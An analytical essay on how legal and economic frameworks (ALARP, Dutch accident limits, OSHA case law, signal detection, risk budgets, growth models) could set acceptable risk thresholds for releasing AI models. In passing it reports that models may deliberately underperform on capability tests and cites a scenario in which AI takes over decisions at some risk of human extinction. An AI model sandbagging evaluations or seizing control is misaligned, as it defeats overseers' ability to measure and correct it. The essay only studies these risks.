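A second argument is that duties not to harm people may be stricter than duties to help them, and the duty holder asking to be excused is, by HSE's definition, the person or organisation that creates the risk. This would support some bias even if everybody knew the risks exactly. But neither argument determines how large the bias should be. If unreliable estimates were the only reason for it, the factor should shrink as the evidence improves.

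Critics complain that the test is vague. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, notes that neither the 1974 Act nor any clear case law defines the term. A company that wants to know whether a factor of 4 is enough may find out only in court. *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, NERA Economic Consulting's report on Britain's nuclear regulator, lists steps that include refining the regulator's guidance on gross disproportion and learning more about what its decisions cost.

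Koessler and colleagues cite writers who argue that ALARP causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. At a factor of 10, a company might have to spend £13.4m to prevent one death, although the same money could prevent ten deaths if other precautions cost £1.34m per death prevented. This objection is serious for a government dividing up a safety budget, but weaker for a private company, which would probably not spend the savings on making strangers safer.

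HSE replies to the complaint about innovation that the law sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. That freedom helps a company that has invented a cheaper safeguard, but it is less help to a company that wants to replace an old plant with a better one. HSE accepts that an existing plant may remain riskier than a new one if upgrading it would cost too much, so an owner might keep the old plant running to avoid the higher standard for new plants.

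Other critics have found the test too lenient. The European Commission argued that European law required employers to ensure safety without any such qualification, but the European Court of Justice rejected its case against Britain in 2007.

### The three tiers of risk

The test of gross disproportion does not decide every case in Britain. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the regulator HSE, divides risks into three regions and gives approximate boundaries for the risk of death.

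| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

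The limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and allows exceptions, even in the top region. It also says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 15,000 for those in mining and quarrying. ONR, the nuclear regulator, explains in its account of the framework that the limits are not exactly the same in every industry.

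HSE built the scheme by combining three approaches that it thought had failed when used alone. A fixed right to protection can make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the danger to any one person. Always requiring the best available technology would make furniture workshops install the same air systems as medicines factories.

The scheme combines fixed thresholds with graded weighing. In the wide middle region, a company has to weigh risk against cost, and the required ratio depends on how large the risk is. Above the upper boundary, normally no benefit can justify the risk. The lower boundary affects only how much attention the regulator gives the risk, since the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions continues below it.

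As a simple illustration, suppose the factor for the public rises from 2 at the lower boundary to 10 at the upper one, with equal steps for each tenfold increase in risk. HSE does not give such a schedule.

| Yearly risk to a member of the public | Disproportion factor | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | No cost is an excuse | 0 |

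The company's freedom to refuse shrinks gradually, and the last step, from 0.1 to 0, is smaller than it would be if the factor were 2 throughout. This answers part of the arbitrariness argument, but somebody still has to defend the boundaries and the factors. HSE says it settled the boundaries through long deliberation and negotiation, which is similar to Ellis's account of lawmakers choosing a number within a reasonable range.

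### Aversion to large accidents

Limits on each person's risk can still permit many deaths. If an AI model raised the yearly risk of death by 1 in 1 million for each of 60 million people, it would kill about 60 people a year, yet each person's added risk would be only at the edge of "broadly acceptable". HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total, so it has a separate limit for major industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

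HSE also believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A limit that allowed an accident ten times as deadly to be one tenth as likely would not reflect this, because the expected deaths would be the same.

The Netherlands long used a steeper rule in planning around hazardous sites. For accidents that kill N or more people, with N at least 10, the maximum yearly frequency was

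0.001 ÷ N²

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended in proportion | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The Dutch value becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths. Local authorities could depart from it if they gave reasons, so it was a strong guide rather than an absolute limit.

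If regulators spend more to prevent each death in a large accident than in small ones, more people may die overall. This is a good objection for anyone who thinks every death matters equally. A defender can answer that disasters do extra damage, such as overwhelming hospitals or destroying a whole town. HSE also mentions the loss of public trust in the authorities. But a regulator could count such damage as part of the harm without changing the ratio.

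Suppose restricting A removes a 10 percent chance of a $21bn disaster, and restricting C removes a 10 percent chance of a $2.1 trillion one. A rule of the Dutch form, applied to money, would set the allowed chance of C's disaster 10,000 times lower than that of A's, because the loss is 100 times larger. Such a rule becomes impossible to check as disasters get larger. For an accident that killed a million people, the Dutch formula gives a limit of one in a quadrillion a year, and no test could show that an AI model met that limit.

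### Significant risk and feasibility in American workplaces

American law on toxic substances at work follows a different pattern, set by two Supreme Court decisions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court struck down the new limit in the Benzene case of 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that OSHA must first find that workers face a significant risk. He gave the examples of a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water, which clearly would not be significant, and a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour, which might well be.

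OSHA has since used 1 in 1,000 as a guide, but it measures the risk over a working life of 45 years. The British upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year. A worker who faced that risk for 45 years would have about a 4.4 percent chance of being killed.

A year later, in the Cotton Dust case, textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show that the benefits of limiting the dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, were reasonable in relation to the costs. The Court disagreed, because Congress had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and feasible means capable of being done. Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits and put workers' health first. A standard can still fail if the industry lacks the technology to meet it or could not survive the expense, but trouble for individual firms is not enough.

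Together, the two cases create a threshold based on risk, with no harm-to-cost ratio above or below it. Suppose a precaution costs 20 times the harm it prevents. A British company could refuse it even if a factor of 10 were applied to the harm. OSHA could require it, provided the risk was significant and the industry could afford it. If the risk is too small to be significant, OSHA cannot set a standard, but a British company must still take a precaution that is cheap enough.

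Under the American approach, the difference between 2.1 and 1.9 would not affect how A and B are treated. Their developers would have to restrict both models if the risks were significant and the industry could bear the cost. C would be a harder case, because losses of $20bn might threaten the whole industry. The feasibility requirement therefore gives some protection against very large costs, as a rising ratio does, but it protects the industry's survival regardless of how much benefit the cost would bring.

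### Attempts to apply the British test to AI

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, several of whom work at HSE, apply the British ALARP principle to a model that checks X-ray images of welds for defects. They compare three methods: an inspector checks every image, the model decides alone, or the model passes the welds it rates most dangerous to an inspector. An inspection costs £350, and a missed defect can cause anything from a leak to a ruptured pressure vessel.

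They tested the model on 246 images, and it passed two of the 64 cracked welds as sound. For sound welds, the mixed method had the lowest expected cost, at about £44 an image. For defective welds, human inspection was cheapest because failures are expensive. If the three kinds of defect were equally common, the mixed method would be best overall only when more than about 84.5 percent of the welds were sound. The comparison assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, which favours human inspection.

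Di Francesco and colleagues then calculate how much more testing is worth paying for. For 100 welds with one type of defect, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further checks would cost more than they are worth, which is a required ratio of 1, as in the Hand formula. Under HSE's factor of 3, the operator might have to spend up to £15,321. Their method is useful for a model with one task and failures that engineers can price, but a general-purpose model has many tasks and failures that engineers cannot price.

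In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They focus on the most capable general-purpose AI systems and criticise AI researchers for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers the whole life of the system, starting with its design. The timing of precautions also affects the cost side of the ratio, because filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be far cheaper than withholding the finished model. A developer that considers precautions only just before release could therefore make safety look more expensive than it needed to be.

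They also see a difficulty with extreme risks. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the harm would seem infinitely severe, and so the risk would seem infinite too. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer might deploy the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

This does not work if the harm really is infinite. Any precaution that even slightly lowered the chance of catastrophe would then have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to take every such precaution, including never releasing the model. If the model might also help prevent some other catastrophe, both sides of the comparison would be infinite and the test would give no answer.

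Putting a finite value on the catastrophe makes the comparison possible again, but the resulting duties are enormous. At HSE's 2003 value for a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at about £10.7 quadrillion. Lowering the chance of that by one in a million would be worth £10.7bn, and at a factor of 10 a developer might have to spend £107bn to do it. Nobody can currently measure such a small change in this kind of risk.

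Feakins and colleagues do not propose a disproportion factor. In their worked example, a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer trains it on human ratings of its answers, then trains it to reason about safety rules before it replies, and finally decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They do not compare cost with benefit at any step, so the example cannot show when the developer may stop reducing the risk.

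British inspectors avoid most such calculations by asking whether a company follows established good practice, and HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to justify not following it. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable AI systems do not yet have comparable industry standards. Copying competitors would not solve this problem, because HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good enough. One unusually careful developer would not set the standard for the rest either, since HSE does not enforce a stricter practice merely because a few firms have adopted it.

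## Fixed cutoffs and weighing when estimates are unreliable

AI developers have no settled good practice to follow, so they have to estimate how likely a disaster is, and they may be badly wrong. Their errors affect both fixed cutoffs and case-by-case weighing. The damage depends partly on whether a developer can restrict a model by degrees.

### How weighing produces a cutoff

Suppose a restriction costs K and removes a probability p of a loss L. The expected harm averted is p × L. At a required ratio of 1, the developer must restrict when this exceeds K, which means when

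p > K ÷ L

If K is $1bn and L is $1,000bn, the cutoff is 0.1 percent. A developer that only weighs harm against cost therefore in effect applies a fixed probability threshold. The threshold rises to 0.2 percent if expected harm must be twice the cost, and falls to about 0.03 percent under a British disproportion factor of 3.

Ellis asked what could determine where a moral cutoff lies. Here K and L determine it, once somebody has justified the required ratio. Mistakes near the cutoff also cost little. For example, if p is 0.11 percent, releasing the model causes $1.1bn of expected harm to save $1bn, a net loss of $0.1bn.

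However, the right cutoff changes with K and L. The cutoff would be 0.5 percent for a model that cost $5bn to restrict and 0.02 percent for one that cost $0.2bn. A company that applied 0.1 percent to both would restrict the first too readily and the second not readily enough.

### Choosing the length of a delay

Weighing gives a yes-or-no answer only when the choice is yes or no. Publishing a model's weights is close to such a choice, but a developer can usually vary the length of a delay. Suppose a delay of d months costs $1bn a month and averts

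8 × (1 − e^(−0.5d))

billion dollars of harm. The early weeks avert the most, perhaps because testers find the worst flaws first. After d months, further delay averts harm at a rate of 4e^(−0.5d) billion dollars a month. The developer should stop when this rate has fallen to the monthly cost:

4e^(−0.5d) = 1, so d = 2 × ln 4 ≈ 2.8 months

The best delay would avert $6bn of harm and cost $2.8bn, a net gain of $3.2bn. A twelve-month pause would avert about $8bn but cost $12bn, so it would fail a yes-or-no test. If nobody had proposed a shorter pause, the developer would then release the model immediately and forgo the $3.2bn. A pause that is too long can also pass the test. A six-month pause would pass because it would avert $7.6bn of harm and cost $6bn, but its net gain would be only half that of the best delay.

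The length of the delay depends on the required ratio of harm averted to cost. A developer that had to avert $2 of harm for each further dollar of cost would wait 1.4 months, while one under a disproportion factor of 3 would wait about 5 months.

The model's danger affects the best delay in the same way. Let H be the harm, in billions of dollars, that an endless delay would avert (8 in the example). The best delay is 2 × ln(H ÷ 2) months if H is above 2, and zero otherwise. This rule still has a cutoff at $2bn, but crossing it has little effect, since the best delay at $2.2bn is about six days. Under a rule like this, nearly identical releases such as A and B would get nearly identical delays.

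The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that a precaution must be specified before anyone can say whether it is justified. He would have regulators estimate the costs of each candidate precaution separately. They would also need a new estimate for each combination, because two measures together may cost or achieve more or less than the sum of their separate costs or effects.

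### Wrongful approvals and wrongful restrictions

If the cutoff is again 0.1 percent and a restriction would actually remove a 0.2 percent chance of the $1,000bn loss, the developer should restrict. But it sees only an estimate of that chance. In this example, the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true value, and 95 percent of estimates lie within a factor of ten of the true value.

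A release that is twice as dangerous as the cutoff allows will pass if its estimated probability is less than half the true one. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the estimate's standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.96, or 0.51, and half the true probability lies 0.30 below the true value, which is 0.59 standard deviations. About 28 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point, so about that share of such releases would go ahead unrestricted.

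These are wrongful approvals. Wrongful restrictions also occur, because a release with a true probability of 0.05 percent has the same 28 percent chance of being estimated above the cutoff. A wrongful approval saves $1bn but adds $2bn of expected harm, for a net loss of $1bn, while a wrongful restriction costs $1bn and averts $0.5bn of expected harm, for a net loss of $0.5bn.

Errors this large would be much larger than the difference between releases A and B. If the developer knew the costs exactly but estimated the harm this badly, A would fall below a required ratio of 2 about 48 percent of the time, and B would reach it about as often. The objection that a sharp line treats similar cases very differently has less force here, because each release is almost equally likely to land on either side of the line.

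Release C would also go unrestricted 48 percent of the time, but the net loss would be $110bn, compared with $1.1bn for A. A better estimate is therefore worth a hundred times as much for C as for A. A standard could require more evidence when more is at stake, even if it kept the same required ratio for every release.

### Where signal detection puts the line

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy signal is strong enough to act on. A regulator compares how likely the evidence would be if the product were dangerous with how likely it would be if the product were harmless. The regulator should restrict the product when the first likelihood exceeds the second by more than this factor:

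(share of harmless products ÷ share of dangerous products) × (net cost of a wrongful restriction ÷ net cost of a wrongful approval)

Suppose half of all releases carry a 0.2 percent risk and half carry a 0.05 percent risk. The factor is 1 × ($0.5bn ÷ $1bn), or 0.5. With estimates as poor as before, the best cutoff is then about 0.05 percent, half what it would be if the developer knew the true probability.

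| Cutoff applied to the estimate | Riskier releases wrongly approved | Safer releases wrongly restricted | Average net loss per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 28% | $0.21bn |
| 0.05% | 12% | 50% | $0.18bn |

The lower cutoff leaves a margin of safety only because one error is worse than the other. But if only one release in five were of the riskier kind, the factor would be 2 and the best cutoff would rise to about 0.2 percent. Unreliable estimates therefore do not justify caution by themselves, which weakens one of the arguments for gross disproportion.

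In Kaivanto's model, the cutoff depends on how harmful errors would be and how common the danger is. He contrasts this with scientists' significance tests, which often treat a p-value of 0.049 very differently from one of 0.051 because of a convention. But regulators have to supply the figures for his model, and nobody knows what share of future AI models will be dangerous.

When evidence is very weak, the best policy in the model is close to all-or-nothing. If 95 percent of estimates were only within a factor of 1,000 of the truth, a developer facing equal numbers of safer and riskier releases would do best to restrict about 94 percent of even the safer ones. If only one release in five were riskier, it would do best to approve about 94 percent of even the riskier ones. When evidence is useless, the slightest imbalance in expected losses decides every case. Kaivanto thinks this helps to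 explain why people who distrust the science polarise, with some wanting to remove every limit on AI and others to shut it down.

He also uses the model to reconcile two principles that lobbyists treat as rivals. Governments adopted a mild form of the precautionary principle at Rio in 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Under the innovation principle, which European industry groups promote, lawmakers should assess how regulation affects innovation. On a mild reading, each principle is a reminder of the harm from one kind of error, and a regulator can take both into account. Stronger versions treat one of the errors as infinitely bad, so a regulator can't weigh it against the other.

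### Waiting for better evidence

Developers can sometimes reduce their errors by waiting. Suppose again that one release in five carries a 0.2 percent risk and the rest carry 0.05 percent. The average risk is 0.08 percent, or $0.8bn of expected harm, which is less than the $1bn cost of restriction. A developer that could not tell the releases apart should therefore approve them all. A perfect test would let it restrict only the riskier fifth, and the average total of harm and cost would fall to $0.6bn. The test would be worth up to $0.2bn per release.

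A developer that publishes the weights before the test is complete loses this benefit, because it can no longer act on the result. Kaivanto includes the value of this lost opportunity in the loss from a wrongful approval. That value is zero if no better evidence is likely to arrive.

One way to collect evidence is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular applications of a general-purpose AI model but not for the model itself.

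*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions another approach, robust decision making, which climate planners use when they cannot agree on probabilities. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The table applies this approach to the earlier delay formula and shows the net gain over releasing the model immediately.

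| Harm that an endless delay would avert | Three-month delay | Twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| $2bn | −$1.4bn | −$10bn |
| $8bn | $3.2bn | −$4bn |
| $32bn | $21.9bn | $19.9bn |

The three-month delay never loses much, and it gains a great deal if the danger is large. A developer could choose it without deciding which row is most likely, but would still have to decide which rows to include. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method is largely untested for the most capable AI systems.

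### Rules and standards

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, with standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. A fixed threshold for AI releases would be a rule in this sense.

Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, because each person has to guess what a court will require and the court has to decide. Suppose a regulator could write a precise rule about AI releases for $50m and apply it for $1m per decision, or write a vague standard for $5m and apply it for $6m per decision. The rule would be cheaper in total after nine decisions. But AI changes quickly, so the regulator might have to rewrite the rule before then.

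People are also more likely to do what a law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. This matters for catastrophic risks, because a court that rules on what the developer should have done only after a disaster is too late to prevent it. Standards have a further weakness in an industry with only a few leading companies, since each can influence what a court will later regard as normal care. Companies can also lobby over a rule, but only until lawmakers settle it.

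Critics usually complain that rules cover some cases they should not and miss others they should, as a flat cutoff of 0.1 percent would. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is set are separate matters. "Restrict when p exceeds K ÷ L" is a rule, although its cutoff differs from case to case, and so is a rising ratio with a published schedule. A law can therefore have graded requirements that developers can work out in advance, provided they can estimate the quantities in the formula.

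### Setting the acceptable risk in advance

Koessler and colleagues favor setting risk ceilings in advance for several reasons, including consistency. A company that measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths, can hold both to the same limit. Without a common limit, it might spend heavily on one danger while tolerating a larger one. They concede that a company could get this benefit without a ceiling, by comparing its risk estimates when it allocates its safety budget.

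A ceiling also gives the estimate consequences, since a company might otherwise commission a risk assessment and then ignore it. It guards against motivated reasoning too, because a company that has spent a fortune training a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable, and a limit the company set earlier is harder to dismiss.

The main argument against ceilings is that the risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the likelihood of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any industry. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

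A fixed cutoff can also make the estimates worse, because a developer that cannot change the cutoff has more reason to produce a low estimate. Suppose the developer of the release with a 0.2 percent risk commissions three independent estimates and reports only the lowest. The chance that the release passes a cutoff of 0.1 percent rises from 28 percent with one estimate to 62 percent. If the developer had to report the middle estimate, the chance would fall to about 19 percent.

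Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors, and that different people estimate each step of a scenario. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the material, increasing the quantity, preparing the weapon and releasing it. Each assessor would then have less control over the final figure. But even small biases would multiply across the steps. If five assessors each gave a probability 20 percent too low, a 0.2 percent risk would be estimated at about 0.07 percent.

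Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk ceilings should inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a ceiling might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, seek permission or run more tests. This is sensible while estimates are weak, but it brings back some of the problem that ceilings were supposed to solve. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. A company that wants to release a model will often be able to find such a reason. It would be safer to let doubts about an estimate justify more testing, but not a release.

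### Newer estimates of AI risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues expected risk ceilings to become more useful as estimates improved. Researchers have since built more detailed models of how AI could cause harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses AI models' test results to estimate probabilities. Because asking human experts is slow, it also tries simulating several experts with a language model. The simulated estimates reflected the difficulty of hacking tasks and rose with an AI model's ability. This is some evidence that the estimates are in the right order, but it does not show that the probabilities are right. Simulated experts that run on the same model may also share its mistakes.

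In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert companies' descriptions of dangerous abilities into expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They also adjust for how the developer releases the model. By their central estimates, a model that can carry out a complete network attack would need its exposure cut to about 1.5 percent of public API access to keep the added harm below $1bn a year, which implies about $67bn a year with full public access.

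The figure is very uncertain because it rests on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500bn a year, with a 90 percent range of $100bn to $1,000bn. The permitted exposure would be about 7.5 percent at the low end of that range and 0.75 percent at the high end. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative. They found too little evidence to give any figure for biological weapons.

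They therefore base their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards on a test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The computing budget is fixed because models get further with more computing power. Earlier models had never finished the attack, but of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

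The trigger applies once a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero, and under the statistical method used, a single success is enough. The greater worry is wrongly approving a model. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. After ten failures, the range of uncertainty still reaches about 31 percent, and it would take 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 5 percent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises testing more whenever the range overlaps the threshold and building a margin of safety into the threshold itself.

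Running more trials cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that estimates may get worse as models improve, because easy tests stop registering new abilities and models may deliberately underperform. Estimates may also leave out the worst outcomes, because no one can foresee every way a general-purpose system might cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can make uncertain estimates look precise, and that companies often leave no safety margin when applying their thresholds.

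The newer methods make it easier to see which assumptions drive an estimate, but they have not made the estimates reliable enough to base a release decision on. Anterola and colleagues take the same view as Koessler and colleagues two years earlier. They say their trigger should help set capability thresholds and prompt closer scrutiny, while companies still assess each release.

### Accumulation over many releases

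As Häggström warned, a limit applied to each release separately can permit a large total risk. Suppose developers make fifty releases, each with an independent 0.09 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. All fifty pass a cutoff of 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9991^50 ≈ 4.4 percent

This does not show that the cutoff was wrong. If each restriction would cost $1bn and the catastrophe would cost $1,000bn, restricting all fifty releases would cost $50bn and avert about $44bn of expected harm. Anyone who thinks only the ratio of harm to cost matters should accept the 4.4 percent risk of catastrophe. People who find it unacceptable must believe either that $1,000bn understates the loss, which economists study using growth models of AI risk, or that total risk should stay below some limit whatever the benefits.

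A fixed cutoff fails if a developer can divide a release into smaller ones. A single update with a 0.18 percent risk would exceed a limit of 0.1 percent, but two updates with a 0.09 percent risk each would pass. Weighing each update's risk against the cost of restricting it would prevent this. If restricting the whole update costs $1bn and restricting each half costs $0.5bn, the cutoff for each half is 0.05 percent, so neither passes.

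The total risk also depends on whether the risks and the errors are independent. If one unknown fact determined whether all fifty models were catastrophic or all were harmless, the total would be 0.09 percent. But developers who use the same method may make the same mistake. If that mistake made every estimate ten times too low, the true total for fifty independent releases would be about 36 percent.

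Judging each release by its marginal risk can hide how risk accumulates across releases. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds little risk to a baseline that already includes the previous ones, so every comparison looks reassuring while the absolute risk keeps rising.

A cumulative risk budget would limit the total risk directly. A budget of 1 percent would allow 11 of the releases. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators made a similar change for rocket launches, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. For AI, there is no agreed way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and discrimination.

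*CENTRY* (2026) sets out a formal risk budget for an AI system, divides it between datasets, hardware and models, and updates the estimates as new evidence arrives. This limits the risk from one system, but fifty systems could each stay within budget and still be dangerous together. A budget for each company has the same weakness. If ten companies could each run a 1 percent risk, the total would be about 9.6 percent, so a regulator would have to set a common budget and divide it among them.

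Dividing the risk budget among companies requires weighing risks against benefits again. If the budget were allocated first come, first served, a model with a 0.09 percent risk and $1bn of benefits could use up the last of it and exclude a later model with the same risk and $10bn of benefits. A regulator could avoid this by auctioning the budget or holding some back, but then it would have to judge how valuable future models will be. And if the risk estimates were too low, companies would have exceeded the budget long before anyone noticed.

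## Economic estimates of how much AI risk the benefits justify

A developer that restricts a model when the chance of disaster exceeds K ÷ L needs to estimate the loss, L. Accident records and court awards can't provide that estimate for human extinction, and the benefits of advanced AI are also hard to value in money. Some economists therefore use economic growth models, which measure the value of both consumption and survival in the same unit, utility.

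Let W₀ be the total value of the future without advanced AI, and W₁ its value if people develop the AI and it turns out safe. Suppose the AI has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, and an extinct humanity has a value of zero. Developing the AI is then better if

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀, which means p < (W₁ − W₀) ÷ W₁

The right-hand side is again K ÷ L, where K is the benefit people forgo without the AI and L is the value of the whole future that extinction would destroy. If the future is worth 95 without AI and 100 with it, the highest acceptable risk is 5 percent. The required ratio is 1 because nobody's losses get extra weight.

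### Jones's trade of growth for risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. Consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(0.1T), and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

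People should keep using the AI as long as

yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the value is about 6. At the start, another year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6 percent of consumption, and brings 10 percent. But as people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because the gain and the loss both affect everyone forever.

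How soon people reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
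|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, people should never start, whichever row applies, because the first year would cost 12 percent of consumption and add only 10 percent. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

The model has a cutoff at a yearly risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent, but the recommended use of AI changes little there. At a yearly risk of 1.6 percent, just below the cutoff, and a risk aversion of 2, people should use the AI for only about four months. Jones's rule is therefore graded, like the earlier rule for choosing the length of a delay.

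On Jones's figures, if risk aversion is 2, utility today is 6 and cannot exceed 7, however much consumption grows. Even infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction, compared with staying at today's living standards.

Jones also points out that poorer people have more reason to accept risk from AI. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. No single cutoff suits both people, even though they would face the same extinction risk.

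### Longer lives

Jones finds that large extinction risks can become acceptable if AI also cures diseases, even with a low discount rate that gives the distant future a lot of weight. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in this way, and they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

As a rough illustration, suppose a person expects to live 40 more years, and AI would either double that by curing diseases or kill everyone today. If only the number of years mattered, they would accept the AI at any risk below 50 percent, because a 50 percent chance of 80 years averages out to 40. This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Someone who counts future people should also ask how many of them would never live if AI killed everyone, and whether those who did live would get the same cures.

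*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post that extends the model, examines whether society should pause before using the AI. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error in the results on pauses. The program had found answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases. The error is a reason to be wary of exact figures from models like these until someone else has reproduced them.

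### A cutoff of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year if people stay in charge. Growth could reach about 30 percent if AI systems took over the main decisions, but this might kill everyone. Assuming a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they conclude that society should develop this AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

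Growth and discounting barely affect that conclusion. With growth of 5 percent instead of 30, the cutoff falls to 0.11 percent. Discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent keep it between 0.08 and 0.28 percent. Risk aversion, on the other hand, changes it enormously:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Same formula if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
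| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The last column replaces one of Growiec and Prettner's assumptions with Jones's. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which life has zero utility. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. At Jones's $40,000 a person, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. This ratio also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. People would then already enjoy more than 99 percent of the utility they could ever have, so growth could add almost none. The 0.28 percent figure depends on this starting point, and with the same risk aversion, 16 percent is easier to defend.

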